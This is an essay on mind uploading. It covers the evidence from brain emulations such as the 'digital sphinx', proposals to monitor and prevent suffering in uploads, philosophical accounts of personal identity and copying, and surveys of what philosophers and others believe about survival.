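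A team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington went further and connected a virtual fly's body to a model of the 302 neurons of a roundworm, which has no legs. They left the connections between the neurons fixed and put trainable networks between the model and the body. They then adjusted those networks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for getting closer to a target, until the legs reproduced the movements of a walking fly. The result, which they called a digital sphinx, walked convincingly.

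The peer reviews published with *The digital sphinx* praise its warning but identify gaps in the evidence. The team says random wiring would have worked equally well, but had not tested this. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the worm's wiring may have supplied a rhythm useful for walking. The same wiring might do much worse at a task such as navigating by sight. One reviewer also asks how the team could have recognised a meaningless model if they hadn't known from the start that it was one.

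The sphinx doesn't match Eon's fly exactly either. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon's account describes links chosen by hand and controllers trained by imitation. But for both the sphinx and the fly, software outside the brain model produced much of the movement, so lifelike movement was weak evidence that the brain model was accurate. Future models could rely less on such software. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* describes a map that joins the fly's brain to its nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings.

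Similar software could hide distress in a human upload. Engineers might add a program that turned rough motor signals into fluent speech, or a simulated face that could show only ordinary expressions. The upload would be easier to talk to, but its friends might never see the grimace or hear the slurring that would have sent a biological person to a doctor. Conversation is admittedly a much harder test than walking to a piece of banana. If an upload could recall things that only the original knew, and no other software had access to them, its brain model would have to be right in many respects, though its mood could still be wrong.

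Comparing the upload's internal activity with the original's would be a better test, but nobody can record enough of a living person's brain to make the comparison.

### Access Monitor Prevent

However, an operator can read the state of every simulated neuron in an upload, which no doctor can do for a patient. Access Monitor Prevent (AMP) is a proposal for using such information to keep digital minds from suffering. Its three steps would apply to any advanced digital system that might be conscious.

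1. Access: developers may create a system only if it is "functionally connected" to a normally functioning human. This means that a series of physically possible replacements could turn one into the other, with no step changing more than a tenth of the system, and every step preserving the organisation that determines behaviour.
2. Monitor: they work out which functional states the system is likely to enter, and therefore what it is likely to experience.
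3. Prevent: they keep it out of any state that goes with suffering in humans, either by shielding it from the causes or by changing how it responds to them.

The replacements only have to be possible; nobody has to carry them out. AMP uses the dancing qualia argument to conclude that a system which passes the test has experiences similar to the human's, if it has any. Its proponents point out that AMP assumes less than functionalism does. Functionalists would expect an antimatter duplicate of you to feel what you feel, but AMP doesn't predict this, because nobody could swap antimatter parts into a living brain without destroying it.

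AMP's proponents conclude that whole-brain emulation is the safest known route to advanced digital minds. Because an emulation copies the organisation of a human brain, what we know about human suffering should carry over to it. Other AI systems, such as those trained on large amounts of data, are organised so differently from people that they would almost certainly fail the test. If they could suffer, we might have no idea when they did.

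This is a good argument for preferring an accurate emulation, but it helps less with a faulty one. Under AMP, only rational, conscious adults without a psychiatric disorder or cognitive impairment count as normally functioning. An upload with badly wrong dopamine levels might not be connected to any such person. In that case, AMP would have forbidden its creation and would offer no reliable way to interpret its states. AMP's proponents consider extending the test to people with unusual conditions, if we can find out what their experiences are like. That might cover an upload whose fault resembled a familiar illness, but not one with a fault no human has ever had.

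Checking whether a system passes is also difficult. AMP forbids building the system to find out, so developers would have to show beforehand, using theory and tests of its parts, that it would have no serious errors. Experts can't yet agree on how to assess even a finished model of a fly.

Monitoring also requires reliable signs of suffering. In healthy volunteers, brain scans can distinguish painful heat from harmless warmth fairly well, but researchers have no equally good marker for dread. Even a good monitor would raise many false alarms. Suppose it checks an upload every minute, catches 95% of distressed minutes, and wrongly reports distress in 5% of calm ones. If the upload is distressed for 1% of its life, only about one alarm in six will be genuine, and the monitor will raise roughly three false alarms an hour. An operator could respond to each alarm by asking the upload how it felt,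 which would be annoying but much better than missing real distress.

The strict form of AMP would also prevent suffering that an uploaded person would probably still want, such as grief when a parent dies. AMP's proponents discuss a looser version that allows limited suffering in lives that are worthwhile overall, but they worry that permitting some suffering could gradually lead to permitting terrible suffering.

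### Pausing, repair and adjusting mood

The quickest way to relieve an upload's distress would be to pause it. If the computer stops updating the model, the upload should feel nothing until the computer resumes, and it needn't lose any memories. An operator could pause an upload for ten years while researchers look for a cure, which a hospital can't do for a biological patient. Sandberg's comparison between the two leaves out this option. But somebody has to pay for the storage and the research, and a paused upload can't tell anyone that it still needs treatment.

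Repair could involve a lot of suffering too. Engineers would probably change a setting, run the upload to see whether the change helped, and return to the saved state if it didn't. If an upload panicked for ten minutes in each of 50 failed attempts, the attempts would add up to more than eight hours of panic, although the repaired upload would remember none of it. Testing small parts of the model separately beforehand would reduce the number of attempts.

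An operator could also change the upload's mood directly, for example by altering the simulated effects of serotonin. AMP's proponents suggest copying pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. They also suggest remapping an upload's feelings more generally. Let v be how pleasant an experience is, with negative numbers for unpleasant ones. One option is to shrink only the negative values:

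v′ = a·v if v is below 0, with a between 0 and 1.

If a burn rates −8 and a headache −3, setting a to 0.1 makes them −0.8 and −0.3. Another option is to raise every rating by the same amount, v′ = v + c. With c = 9, the burn becomes 1 and the headache 6. The upload would still prefer the headache to the burn, and a cup of coffee to either, but it would never feel bad. Nobody knows how to make such a precise change in a brain, or whether a person's feelings fit on one scale. The change might also be dangerous. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, though an upload could replace a damaged simulated body.

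The most serious danger is that an adjustment might remove the signs of distress but leave the distress. Surgical patients who have been given a muscle relaxant occasionally wake up during an operation and feel pain, but look calm because they can't move. An operator who turned down an upload's tendency to complain could likewise leave it in distress with no visible sign. So the operator would need to check that the change had affected the cause of the distress, and not just the upload's speech and expressions.

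Even a change that really made an upload feel better could stop it from making a fair complaint. If an upload is miserable because it works 16 hours a day, raising its serotonin doesn't shorten its hours, and the upload may stop asking for a shorter day. It is fairer to change its working conditions first.

A large enough adjustment might also produce someone whom the original's friends wouldn't recognise, which raises the question of how much a person can change and still be the same person. AMP's proponents accept that altering a mind's beliefs or desires to spare it suffering could amount to brainwashing. They reply that anyone who creates a digital mind has to shape it somehow. That may be a fair defence for a mind designed from scratch, but an upload already has a character and wishes of its own, and the operator can ask what it wants.

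When a treatment alters a person's mental state, it isn't always obvious whether to ask them about continuing it while it is on or off. In 2004, Dutch doctors described a man with Parkinson's disease whose brain electrode let him move but made him manic. With it off, he was lucid but bedridden. The doctors asked him in that state, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. An operator could likewise suspend an adjustment to an upload and ask the upload whether to restore it. If the upload were too distressed to answer without the adjustment, the operator would have to rely on instructions the original person had left before the scan.

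## Whether the upload is the same person

Suppose an upload spends its first month gasping for air because an engineer set the level of one simulated chemical too high. The woman whose brain was scanned had reason to dread that month for her own sake only if she is the upload. Whether she is depends on personal identity, the relation that makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another time.

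Two people can be exactly alike without being the same person. Two new cars of the same model may be indistinguishable, but scratching one does not scratch the other. An upload could also be exactly like the original and still be somebody else. Philosophers who discuss this usually assume that the upload is accurate and can feel, since otherwise there would be no distress and so no question of whose it was.

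### Same mind or same body

Walker's *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011) starts from a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller on Earth presses a button, and a scanner records the state of every cell in the traveller's body, destroys the body, and sends the record to Mars by radio. The signal arrives three minutes later, and another machine builds an exact copy out of new matter. The copy wakes up and remembers pressing the button. Destructive scanning followed by emulation is much the same, except that the copy runs on a computer.

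If identity depends on the mind, the traveller gets to Mars. John Locke, who gave an early version of this view in the 17th century, is usually read as tying identity to memory. In 1785, Thomas Reid objected with the example of an old general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer. The officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten it. If identity depended on memory, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general wouldn't be the boy. That is impossible, because if a is b and b is c, then a is c.

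Parfit avoided the problem by counting two stages of a life as psychologically continuous if overlapping chains of strong connections join them, as they do the general and the boy. Two stages are strongly connected if at least half as many memories, intentions, beliefs and traits carry over between them as normally do from one day to the next. On the usual psychological account, a later person is the same person as an earlier one if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is continuous with the earlier person in the same way.

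Whether an upload is the same person can depend on what causes it to have the original's memories. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, distinguishes a wide view, which accepts any cause, from a narrow view, which requires the same brain or other mental hardware to keep working throughout. On the wide view, a scan that kills the original can still preserve the person, because the scan data cause the upload to have her memories. On the narrow view, the upload is someone else because it runs on different hardware. Weber considers the narrow view the closest thing to a standard one.

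Defenders of the biological account hold that each of us is a human animal and lasts as long as that animal lives. On this view, an upload can't be the original, however much it remembers, because it isn't an animal. The account also implies that a patient in a permanent vegetative state still exists. Many people find the account hard to accept when they imagine surgeons keeping someone's brain awake after the rest of the body has died, because the person still seems to be there. Some biological theorists agree that the person is still there, and say that the animal goes where its brain goes. Their version still rules out surviving as an upload made from a scan.

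Walker reports that most of the students and friends he asked would refuse to use Parfit's machine. He thinks a different case brings out what they really value. In it, you are about to have a stroke that will destroy many of your memories and much of your intelligence. Aliens offer to make a perfect copy of you without the faulty arteries, but only one of the two bodies may live. Most people he asked would rather the copy survived. Walker concludes that more of what is essential to a person survives in the copy than in the original body after the stroke.

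But people might prefer the copy because it could finish their book or look after their children. Walker tries to rule this out by stipulating that the choice is entirely selfish, though people may not be able to set their other motives aside. Pain is a better test of self-interest. In 1970, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined someone telling you that he will torture you tomorrow, but will first erase your memories and replace them with another person's. Most people would still be frightened, which suggests that they expect to feel whatever happens to their body. The two cases support opposite answers, and each describes the outcome in a way that favours one of them, as when Williams's torturer calls the victim "you" throughout.

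Walker also asks how we would react if we learned that aliens had been replacing our bodies with exact copies every night. Nobody would say that they were born this morning and that their driving licence belonged to someone else. This is a good reason to think fear of the unknown explains some of the reluctance to use Parfit's machine. But we would have strong practical reasons to keep our licences and children whether or not we were the same people, and some people might still be afraid to go to sleep.

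### The duplication argument

A scan that leaves the original person alive is a problem for the view that an accurate copy is the same person. Let O be the person before the scan, B the person who gets up from the scanner afterwards, and U the upload.

1. Suppose U is O, because U has O's memories and character.
2. B has them too, so B is also O.
3. If U is O and B is O, then U is B.
4. But U and B are two people. One can be in pain while the other is comfortable, and one can die before the other.
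5. So they can't both be O. B has O's body as well as O's mind, so B has the better claim, and U is not O.
6. Whether U is O depends only on how those two are related, and not on what happens to a third party such as B.
7. A scan that kills O produces U in the same way. So U is not O in that case either.

The blog Practical Ethics compares uploading to twinning. About 1 in 200 early embryos split into identical twins within days of conception. The twins are two different individuals, so they can't both be the embryo they came from.

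Step 6 has strange implications for brain surgery, even though it looks like common sense. Surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, and nobody doubts that the patient survives. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) discusses a thought experiment in which both halves live on in separate bodies. If each half carried the patient's memories, two people would have an equal claim to be the patient, and they couldn't both be right. Step 6 then implies that the patient wouldn't have survived even if one half had died on the operating table. Anyone who thinks that people go where their working brain goes should find this hard to believe. The duplication argument therefore raises a problem for brain surgery as well as for uploading.

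The philosopher Robert Nozick rejected step 6. On his closest-continuer view, a later person is the same as an earlier one if the later person's features grew out of the earlier person's, the two are similar enough, and no one else continues the earlier person as closely. If the scan kills the original, the upload is the only candidate and can be her. If she survives the scan, she is the closer continuer and the upload is someone new. If the scan kills her and technicians start two equally good uploads, neither is her because the two are tied.

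This view fits many everyday judgements, but it has an odd consequence for what people have reason to fear. Suppose a woman is about to undergo destructive scanning and knows that her upload will wake up in pain. The view implies that if a technician in another building also starts a second copy, the woman will not be the one in pain. It is hard to believe that starting the second copy could spare her the pain without changing anything about the first upload.

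Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, defends branching identity, the view that one person can continue as two. He compares the scan to cell division, which leaves two descendants of equal standing and no original. A common objection is that after a non-destructive scan you would obviously still be looking out of your old eyes. Wiley points out that this assumes the answer by using "you" for the biological person. After the scan, one person would look out of the old eyes and think the procedure had failed, while another would look out of new ones and think it had worked.

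Wiley adds that a sudden change of viewpoint can't end a person, since a child who falls asleep in the car and is carried to bed wakes up as the same child. That seems right, but a defender of the bodily view can agree, because on that view the child is the same because the body is the same. Wiley therefore shows that still seeing through the old eyes is poor evidence against branching, but not that the old brain has no better claim than the upload to be the original person.

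Defenders of branching identity must also answer step 3. If both successors were strictly identical to the original, they would be identical to each other. To avoid this, the philosopher David Lewis suggested in 1976 that two people were present all along but shared their earlier life, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. His account is logically consistent, but it means that the number of people in a room today can depend on whether someone copies one of them next year.

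Branching also changes whose pain a person has reason to fear. Before a non-destructive scan, the original has reason to fear both the upload's pain and the biological successor's. After the scan, the biological successor will never feel the upload's pain, so she has no reason to fear it for her own sake.

Walker prefers to distinguish types from tokens. *Hamlet* is a type, and each printed copy is a token of it. Shakespeare's manuscript is lost, but the play survives. Walker thinks the bodily account is right about tokens of a person and the psychological account is right about types. Destructive uploading would therefore destroy the token and preserve the type. He thinks the trade could be worthwhile for someone who gained a much longer life.

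This explains why someone might regret losing their body and yet be glad that an upload would carry on. But it doesn't help much with distress, because tokens, not types, feel pain. Suppose a non-destructive upload is in agony while the original person feels fine. The two are tokens of one type, at least when the upload first wakes, but she doesn't feel its pain. If sharing a type doesn't make the upload's agony hers while she is alive, it is hard to see how it could if the scan had killed her.

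In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) argues that uploading can work only if a mind is an abstract object, like a book that exists in many copies. The leading theories of identity instead treat a mind as a particular thing. In *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, Brenner (2024) considers several things that an uploaded person might be, including a pattern, a soul, a computer or part of a computer. Anyone who believes that people are patterns must explain how a pattern can be in pain at a given time. The natural answer is that one instance of the pattern is in pain, but then the original person needs to know whether she will be that instance.

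### Parfit's claim that identity is not what matters

Parfit accepted that nobody can be identical to two people, but denied that this makes copying as bad as death. He argued that if one half of your brain survives in a new body, with your memories and character, you have what you want from survival. If both halves survive this way, your relation to each successor is just as good as before, and the only difference is that there is a second one. You can't be both of them, so strictly you no longer exist, but it seems absurd to count this as a failure when either half surviving alone would have been a success. Parfit concluded that what we have reason to care about is psychological continuity and connectedness, whatever their cause, and that identity matters only because it normally accompanies them.

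For uploading, this answers most of the duplication argument. Someone could grant every step, agree that the upload isn't the original, and still say that being uploaded is about as good as ordinary survival, or about as bad as surviving to suffer if the upload suffers. If what matters in surviving until next week carries over to the upload, the original should fear its distress much as she would fear her own pain at the dentist next week.

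Parfit tested the claim on a harder case, in which the scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. He can talk to his copy on Mars, who will finish his book and love his children. Parfit thought that dying in this situation was about as good as ordinary survival. Most people in it would probably still be afraid, because they could expect to feel the heart attack but not the life on Mars. According to Walker, Parfit still had some doubt that he would survive a trip in the machine. Such doubt suggests that people who hope to survive want more than a continuation of their memories and plans, although it isn't an argument for that view.

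Parfit's view also makes self-interest a matter of degree, because psychological connections fade. Suppose, for illustration, that an upload loses half of its direct connections to its original with every 20 years it lives through. After 100 years, only 1/2⁵, or about 3%, would remain. An upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would reach that point in about five weeks of outside time. Parfit thought it could be rational to care less about one's own future as the connections weaken, so the original would have less reason to fear distress late in the upload's life. Williams's torture case challenges this idea, because people don't seem to fear torture less when they expect to have forgotten everything by then.

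Some philosophers think identity is a further fact, beyond anything about bodies and psychology. It might depend on a soul, for example. If so, an upload could have all of the original's memories without being the same person, and no test would reveal the difference. Parfit replied with a range of cases in which surgeons replace between 1% and 100% of a person's cells and psychology with somebody else's. A further fact would presumably have to stop holding at some exact percentage, even though nothing noticeable would happen there. Parfit thought that in the middle cases, once we knew how much the surgeons had replaced, we would know everything there was to know. But a person waiting for the operation would want to know whether they would feel the pain afterwards, and telling them that 37% of them will be there doesn't seem to answer that. This is probably a large part of why people believe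 in a further fact.

### Replacing the brain gradually

Many people who would refuse a destructive scan would accept having their neurons replaced with chips one at a time. Wiley and Koene think this preference is a mistake. They suppose that both procedures end with identical artificial brains, and compare each with an operation that replaces every neuron at the same instant.

Instant replacement and a destructive scan differ mainly in distance. A chip has to sit next to the neuron it replaces, so the neuron's function moves by perhaps 10 to 100 millionths of a metre. A scan might move it across a room. Wiley and Koene find it arbitrary to say that a person survives a move of a hair's breadth but not one of five metres. Gradual and instant replacement differ mainly in speed. Even replacing a whole brain over 100 days means replacing 10,000 neurons a second, and doing it in one day means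 replacing a million a second. If the person survives the slow version but not the fast one, there must be either an exact speed above which she dies or a range of speeds at which she partly survives. Wiley and Koene reject both options and conclude that people survive either all three procedures or none of them.

Weber replies that speed matters for ordinary objects. A car is still the same car after years of repairs, but if a mechanic throws away all its parts overnight and builds the same model from new ones, the owner has a new car. He attributes the difference to how much an object causes its own later states. When a repair is small, the old parts mostly determine what the object does next, and the new part has time to become one of them.

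Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three steps to become an old one. In general, if an object has N parts, r of them are replaced at each step, and a new part takes k steps to settle in, then the proportion of old parts levels off at

1 − kr/N, as long as kr is no more than N.

With N = 100 and k = 3, replacing one part per step keeps the proportion at 97%, replacing five keeps it at 85%, and replacing ten keeps it at 70%. Replacing all 100 at once reduces it to zero. Weber concludes that a gradually replaced brain remains one piece of hardware, while instant replacement and scanning each produce a second one. So on the narrow psychological view, a person could survive gradual replacement but not a scan.

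The weak point is the settling-in time, which is how long a chip must be in place before it counts as part of the brain. If a chip needs an hour, only 0.04% of the brain would be unsettled at any moment of a 100-day replacement, and about 4% during a one-day replacement. If it needs a day, a one-day replacement would end with a brain made almost entirely of unsettled chips. Nobody knows how to measure this time for a brain, and a chip that does its neuron's job immediately might reasonably count as part of the brain straight away. Weber's model gives a clear answer only for very slow and instant replacement, and he accepts that the cases in between may have a hidden boundary or no definite answer.

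Even so, Weber argues more convincingly that a difference is possible. Wiley and Koene rely heavily on the fact that the finished brains are physically the same, but the identity of ordinary things can depend on their history. A perfect replica of a statue isn't the original statue, even if no instrument can tell them apart. Whether people are like statues in this respect remains open. On the wide psychological view they aren't, and gradual replacement has no advantage.

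The biological account also favors gradual replacement over a scan, but for a different reason: the rest of the body stays alive. At that point, though, the patient has an artificial brain inside a human head and isn't yet running on a server. Moving the artificial brain to a laboratory would keep the same hardware running. Copying its state to another computer would be a scan like any other, and anyone who chose gradual replacement to avoid being copied would again face the question of whether the copy is the same person.

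### Identity as a social matter

Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, argue that personal identity is largely a social construct, meaning that whether someone counts as the same person depends on social arrangements and could have been different under others. Their main example is the Dalai Lama, whom Tibetan Buddhists recognise as the reincarnation of his predecessor. To count as the same person, an upload might similarly need friends who treat it as the original and a community that believes the person survived uploading.

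Social factors could affect whether an upload is the original person in two ways. They could cause it to have the features that make it the original, as when old friends keep its habits and jokes alive. Or they could be part of what being the original means, just as being a landlord involves having tenants. Bamford and Danaher disagree about how much identity depends on social factors. One thinks there are only beliefs about identity and no objective truth about it. The other thinks social conditions matter a lot but may not fully determine identity.

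Their view is convincing for marriages, debts and property. Walker makes a related argument about crime. If the law treated every copy as a new person, a murderer who believed in psychological continuity could kill a rival, step into a copying machine and come out legally innocent. That is a good reason for courts to hold the copy responsible, but they can do so without deciding whether it is the same person as the murderer. Similarly, a company that takes over another may have to pay its debts, even though the two were once separate companies.

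Bamford and Danaher also apply their view to whether "I" will continue, where it is much less convincing. A court ruling that a patient will be somebody else tomorrow would not spare the patient tomorrow's toothache. Social recognition could affect how much distress an upload feels, since a family's rejection would hurt, but it doesn't seem able to determine whether the original person will be the one who feels it.

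### What people believe

In late 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, surveyed 1,785 academic philosophers, 23% of those it invited. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives the wording of the three questions relevant to uploading. Respondents could accept or lean towards an answer, and could choose more than one answer on identity.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" | Death 54.2%, survival 27.5%, other 18.4% |
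| "Teletransporter (new matter): death or survival?" | Death 40.1%, survival 35.2%, other 24.8% |
| "Personal identity: biological view, psychological view, or further-fact view?" | Psychological 43.7%, biological 19.1%, further-fact 14.9%, other 26.6% |

About 1,000 of the philosophers answered the uploading question, which was optional for many of them. The results were similar among those who had to answer it, so enthusiasts probably didn't distort the figures much.

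Some philosophers may have answered "death" because they doubt that an emulation would feel anything, so the majority for that answer doesn't show that most respondents think a conscious copy would be someone else. The teletransporter question avoids this problem because the copy has a normal biological brain, and on that question philosophers are almost evenly split. The psychological view also has more support than the view that a person survives either procedure. Some of its supporters presumably hold the narrow version, which requires the same brain.

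People who work on preserving bodies and brains for later revival are much more optimistic. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked 22 of them for their views on "whole brain emulation as a revival option for yourself", assuming it was "done optimally". They asked anyone not interested in being preserved to answer as if they were someone they knew who had signed up.

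| Would it be revival and allow for continuity of experience? | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect so | 13 (59%) |
| Lean towards yes | 3 (14%) |
| Unsure | 1 (5%) |
| Lean towards no | 1 (5%) |
| Mostly or fully expect not | 4 (18%) |

The sample is tiny and came from speakers at a biostasis conference and from the organisers' contacts. People who expect emulation to revive them have more reason to enter the field, and people already in it have more reason to hope that it will. Even so, nearly a quarter leaned towards no. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of cryonicists, people who favour freezing the dead for later revival, in which only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

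People's answers to stories about copying and body swaps may also be unreliable. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports that earlier experiments seemed to show that people judge such stories inconsistently, and that many philosophers now distrust the stories. The paper tests whether people are inconsistent and, if so, whether cognitive bias is the cause. None of these surveys can settle who is right, but when specialists are this divided, someone facing a scan shouldn't be confident either way about whether the upload's distress will be hers.

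### Whose distress it would be

The table applies each account to an upload that suffers, and gives the answer to the original's question, "Will that be me?"

| Account | The scan kills the original | The original survives the scan | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological, any cause | Yes, if there is only one upload | No | Yes |
| Psychological, same hardware | No | No | Yes, if the chips become part of the brain |
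| Biological | No | No | Yes, while the body lives |
| Closest continuer | Yes, if close enough and without an equal rival | No | Yes, if close enough |
| Branching | Yes | Yes, when asked before the scan | Yes |
| Type and token | Same type, different token | Same type, different token | Same type; same token while the body lives |
| Further fact | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell |

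Parfit would say that the original has much the same reason to be afraid in all these cases, whether or not the upload is the same person. On the social view, identity depends on how other people treat the upload.

If the upload is a different person, the original has no more self-interested reason to fear its pain than a stranger's. She may still care about it, as parents care about their children's pain. She also has reason to worry about a destructive scan, because it would kill her. Her death would be a serious loss even if she felt no pain or distress.

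The upload's month of gasping is equally bad whichever account is right. If the upload feels, then someone is short of breath, and the feeling is no milder for belonging to a person who began to exist that morning. Let q be the probability that the upload feels, p the probability that it is the original if it does, and D the hours of distress it would undergo if it feels. Then

expected distress for the original = p × q × D
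expected distress for anyone = q × D.

If q is 0.6, p is 0.3 and D is 100 hours, the original should expect 18 hours of distress for herself, but her decision would create 60 expected hours in total. Lowering p reduces only the first figure. If she became certain that uploads are new people, she could stop worrying for herself, but she would still have as much reason to worry about the upload.

Someone considering a scan might have even more reason to worry about the upload's suffering if the upload is a different person. People may accept painful surgery for their own benefit, and if the upload is still her, her agreement to the scan covers what she later undergoes. If the upload is someone else, she has accepted a risk on behalf of a person who didn't yet exist and so couldn't be asked.

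## Knowing oneself to be a copy, and facing deletion or endless life

An upload with an accurate brain model, a comfortable simulated body and good company could still be unhappy about being an upload. It has to live with whatever answer it reaches about whether it is the same person as the original, a question the original could treat as philosophy before the scan.

### Waking up as the copy

Suppose Ruth undergoes destructive scanning, and her upload wakes up remembering her wedding. If the upload decides that it is not Ruth, it must also accept that it has never met the husband it remembers marrying, and that it exists because she died. It might feel like an impostor in her marriage, and it might feel guilty, as some heart transplant recipients do about their donor's death.

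An upload could also grieve, though in an odd way. *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* (Wilkinson, 2023) describes grief as pain at the loss of a relationship, which is why people grieve deeply even when a terrible illness had made the death welcome. Ruth's upload never had a relationship with Ruth, so it hasn't lost anyone it used to talk to. It seems more likely to mourn the marriage, if it concludes that the marriage was Ruth's and not its own.

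If Ruth survives the scan, the upload has no death to feel guilty about, but she becomes its rival, since both remember buying the house, love the same man and answer to the same name. Sandberg, speaking to Live Science, asked what would happen to a marriage or a contract when one party is copied, and whether copies would start with equal shares of the original's property. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, discusses Parfit's remark that duplicates would complicate each other's lives. Living alongside one's duplicate could be uncanny, and finding that a lover now exists twice could be upsetting. But two duplicates could pursue ambitions that one person would have to choose between. Identical twins mostly get on well, which is mildly encouraging, but they don't start out with the same spouse, as Ruth and her upload would.

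The worry that an upload would feel like an impostor looks weaker because a faithful copy starts with the original's attitudes. If the original thought survival meant that their memories and character continued, the upload will think so too, and will find that they have continued. Most people who freely choose destructive scanning presumably either expect to survive it or don't much mind if they don't. Their uploads would probably wake up content on this point.

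Learning that one is a copy is most likely to distress people whose attitudes don't suit life as an upload. A dying person might have agreed to a scan without believing in it, because there was nothing to lose. Someone else might have made a backup without imagining being the backup. The online essay *your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat* declares indifference to whether a being like its writer exists in the future. If the writer were scanned anyway, the upload would begin life with a low opinion of copies and then learn that it was one. This could be unpleasant at first, though the upload might quickly decide that copies matter after all.

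Inherited attitudes don't prevent rivalry, because two people who want exactly the same things are more likely to quarrel over them. A more accurate copy makes this worse. Ruth could reduce the conflict by dividing her property before the scan. If she accepts that she will continue as both people, she has a selfish reason to divide it fairly. Her marriage is harder to divide, and her husband will have his own views about any arrangement.

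### How well people predict their own reactions

If the upload inherits Ruth's attitudes, it will react as she would on learning that she was a copy. She may be wrong about what that reaction would be.

People usually expect bad news to upset them more than it does. In a 1999 study, people waiting for the result of an HIV test expected a positive result to distress them more than it distressed people who had recently received one. Similarly, some locked-in patients rated their lives higher than their relatives would have guessed. This suggests that someone who dreads waking up as a copy may be overestimating how much it would distress them.

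But people can also take good news worse than they expected. In the early 1990s, Canadian researchers followed people who had learned that they probably didn't carry the gene for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder. About a tenth of them had trouble coping, some because they had planned their lives around dying young. Someone eager to be uploaded might likewise feel lost after getting what she wanted.

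All these people were reacting to news that others had received before them, whereas nobody has ever learned that they are an upload. A volunteer could get slightly better evidence by agreeing to wake up several times in a convincing virtual room, without knowing whether the scan had already happened. This would give her some idea of how she would react in her first ten minutes as an upload, but not in her second year, and she might guess that it was a rehearsal.

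Deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's and some other conditions with implanted electrodes, is a rough comparison to uploading. Some patients who agree to the brain operation later wonder whether they are still themselves. In 2006, Michael Schüpbach and colleagues described 29 people with Parkinson's whose movement had improved a great deal after the treatment. About two thirds said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves, and some compared themselves to robots.

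Researchers dispute how often deep brain stimulation changes patients' personalities. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2018 that the large ethics literature on these changes was based on a small number of first-hand studies, and often cited the same few cases. Some patients treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder told Sanneke de Haan and colleagues that the stimulation had made them more themselves, because they saw the illness as foreign to them.

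The comparison covers only part of what an upload would go through. Electrodes change how the brain works, and doctors usually change the patient's drugs too, so some of the strangeness probably has a direct physical cause. A perfect emulation wouldn't be affected this way, though a faulty one might be. But some of the Paris patients seem to have been reacting to the idea of having a machine inside them, or to a sudden change in what they could do and what their families expected of them, and even a perfect emulation would face both.

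### Whether giving up the self eases the fear of death

Parfit said changing his mind about personal identity had made him less afraid of death. When he believed in a deep self, his life seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. When he stopped believing in it, the walls disappeared, other people seemed closer, and he cared less about the rest of his own life. Views like his might comfort an upload that worried about being a copy or being deleted.

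Parfit claimed both that his view makes it rational to care less about death and that people who accept it do care less. Wilkinson points out that these claims are separate. A person could correctly accept Parfit's view and still be terrified of death.

Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (*Death and the Self*, 2018) tested the second claim by comparing people with different beliefs about the self. Buddhist doctrine teaches that no lasting self exists and that seeing this removes the fear of death. The researchers surveyed Tibetan monastics living in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans who were mostly either Christian or non-religious. They asked 520 people how similar they expected to be to themselves in a week, a year and five years, and whether an unchanging core self lasts through life. A largely overlapping group selected from a list the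 thoughts that reassured them about death. One option was that no self stays the same over time anyway.

Nearly 1,600 people also rated how much various aspects of dying a year from now frightened them. Four of the 31 items concerned self-annihilation, such as the destruction of one's personality.

| Group | Connection to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Reassured by the lack of a lasting self | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) |
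|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | Christian 0%, non-religious 9% | Christian 3.11, non-religious 3.33 |

The monastics denied the self more firmly than any other group, but they also feared its destruction the most. Thirty Buddhist scholars, answering as they thought a good Buddhist should, rated this fear at only 2.23 on average. The monastics' total fear of death across all 31 items was about the same as that of most other groups.

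The monastics were also less generous. Nichols and colleagues asked 1,181 people to imagine that they were dying and had one dose of a medicine that would give them six more months. They could give it to a stranger with the same disease, who might gain anything from a month to more than five years. Even if the stranger would gain more than five years, 72% of the monastics would keep the dose, compared with between 26% and 34% of the Hindus, Christians and non-religious Americans.

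This counts against Parfit's psychological claim, but it doesn't show that denying the self makes people afraid. The monastics differ from the other groups in many ways, and they may think about death more. *Death and Happiness*, an ethnographic study of Tibetan Buddhists, observes that they fear death because they understand it intimately, and that practitioners put the fear to use. The checklist also looks unreliable, since two thirds of the Hindus ticked the item about having no lasting self although most of them believed in a lasting self. Outside the monasteries, groups with very different beliefs about the self had similar average fear scores, so the simplest reading is that such beliefs have little effect on fear.

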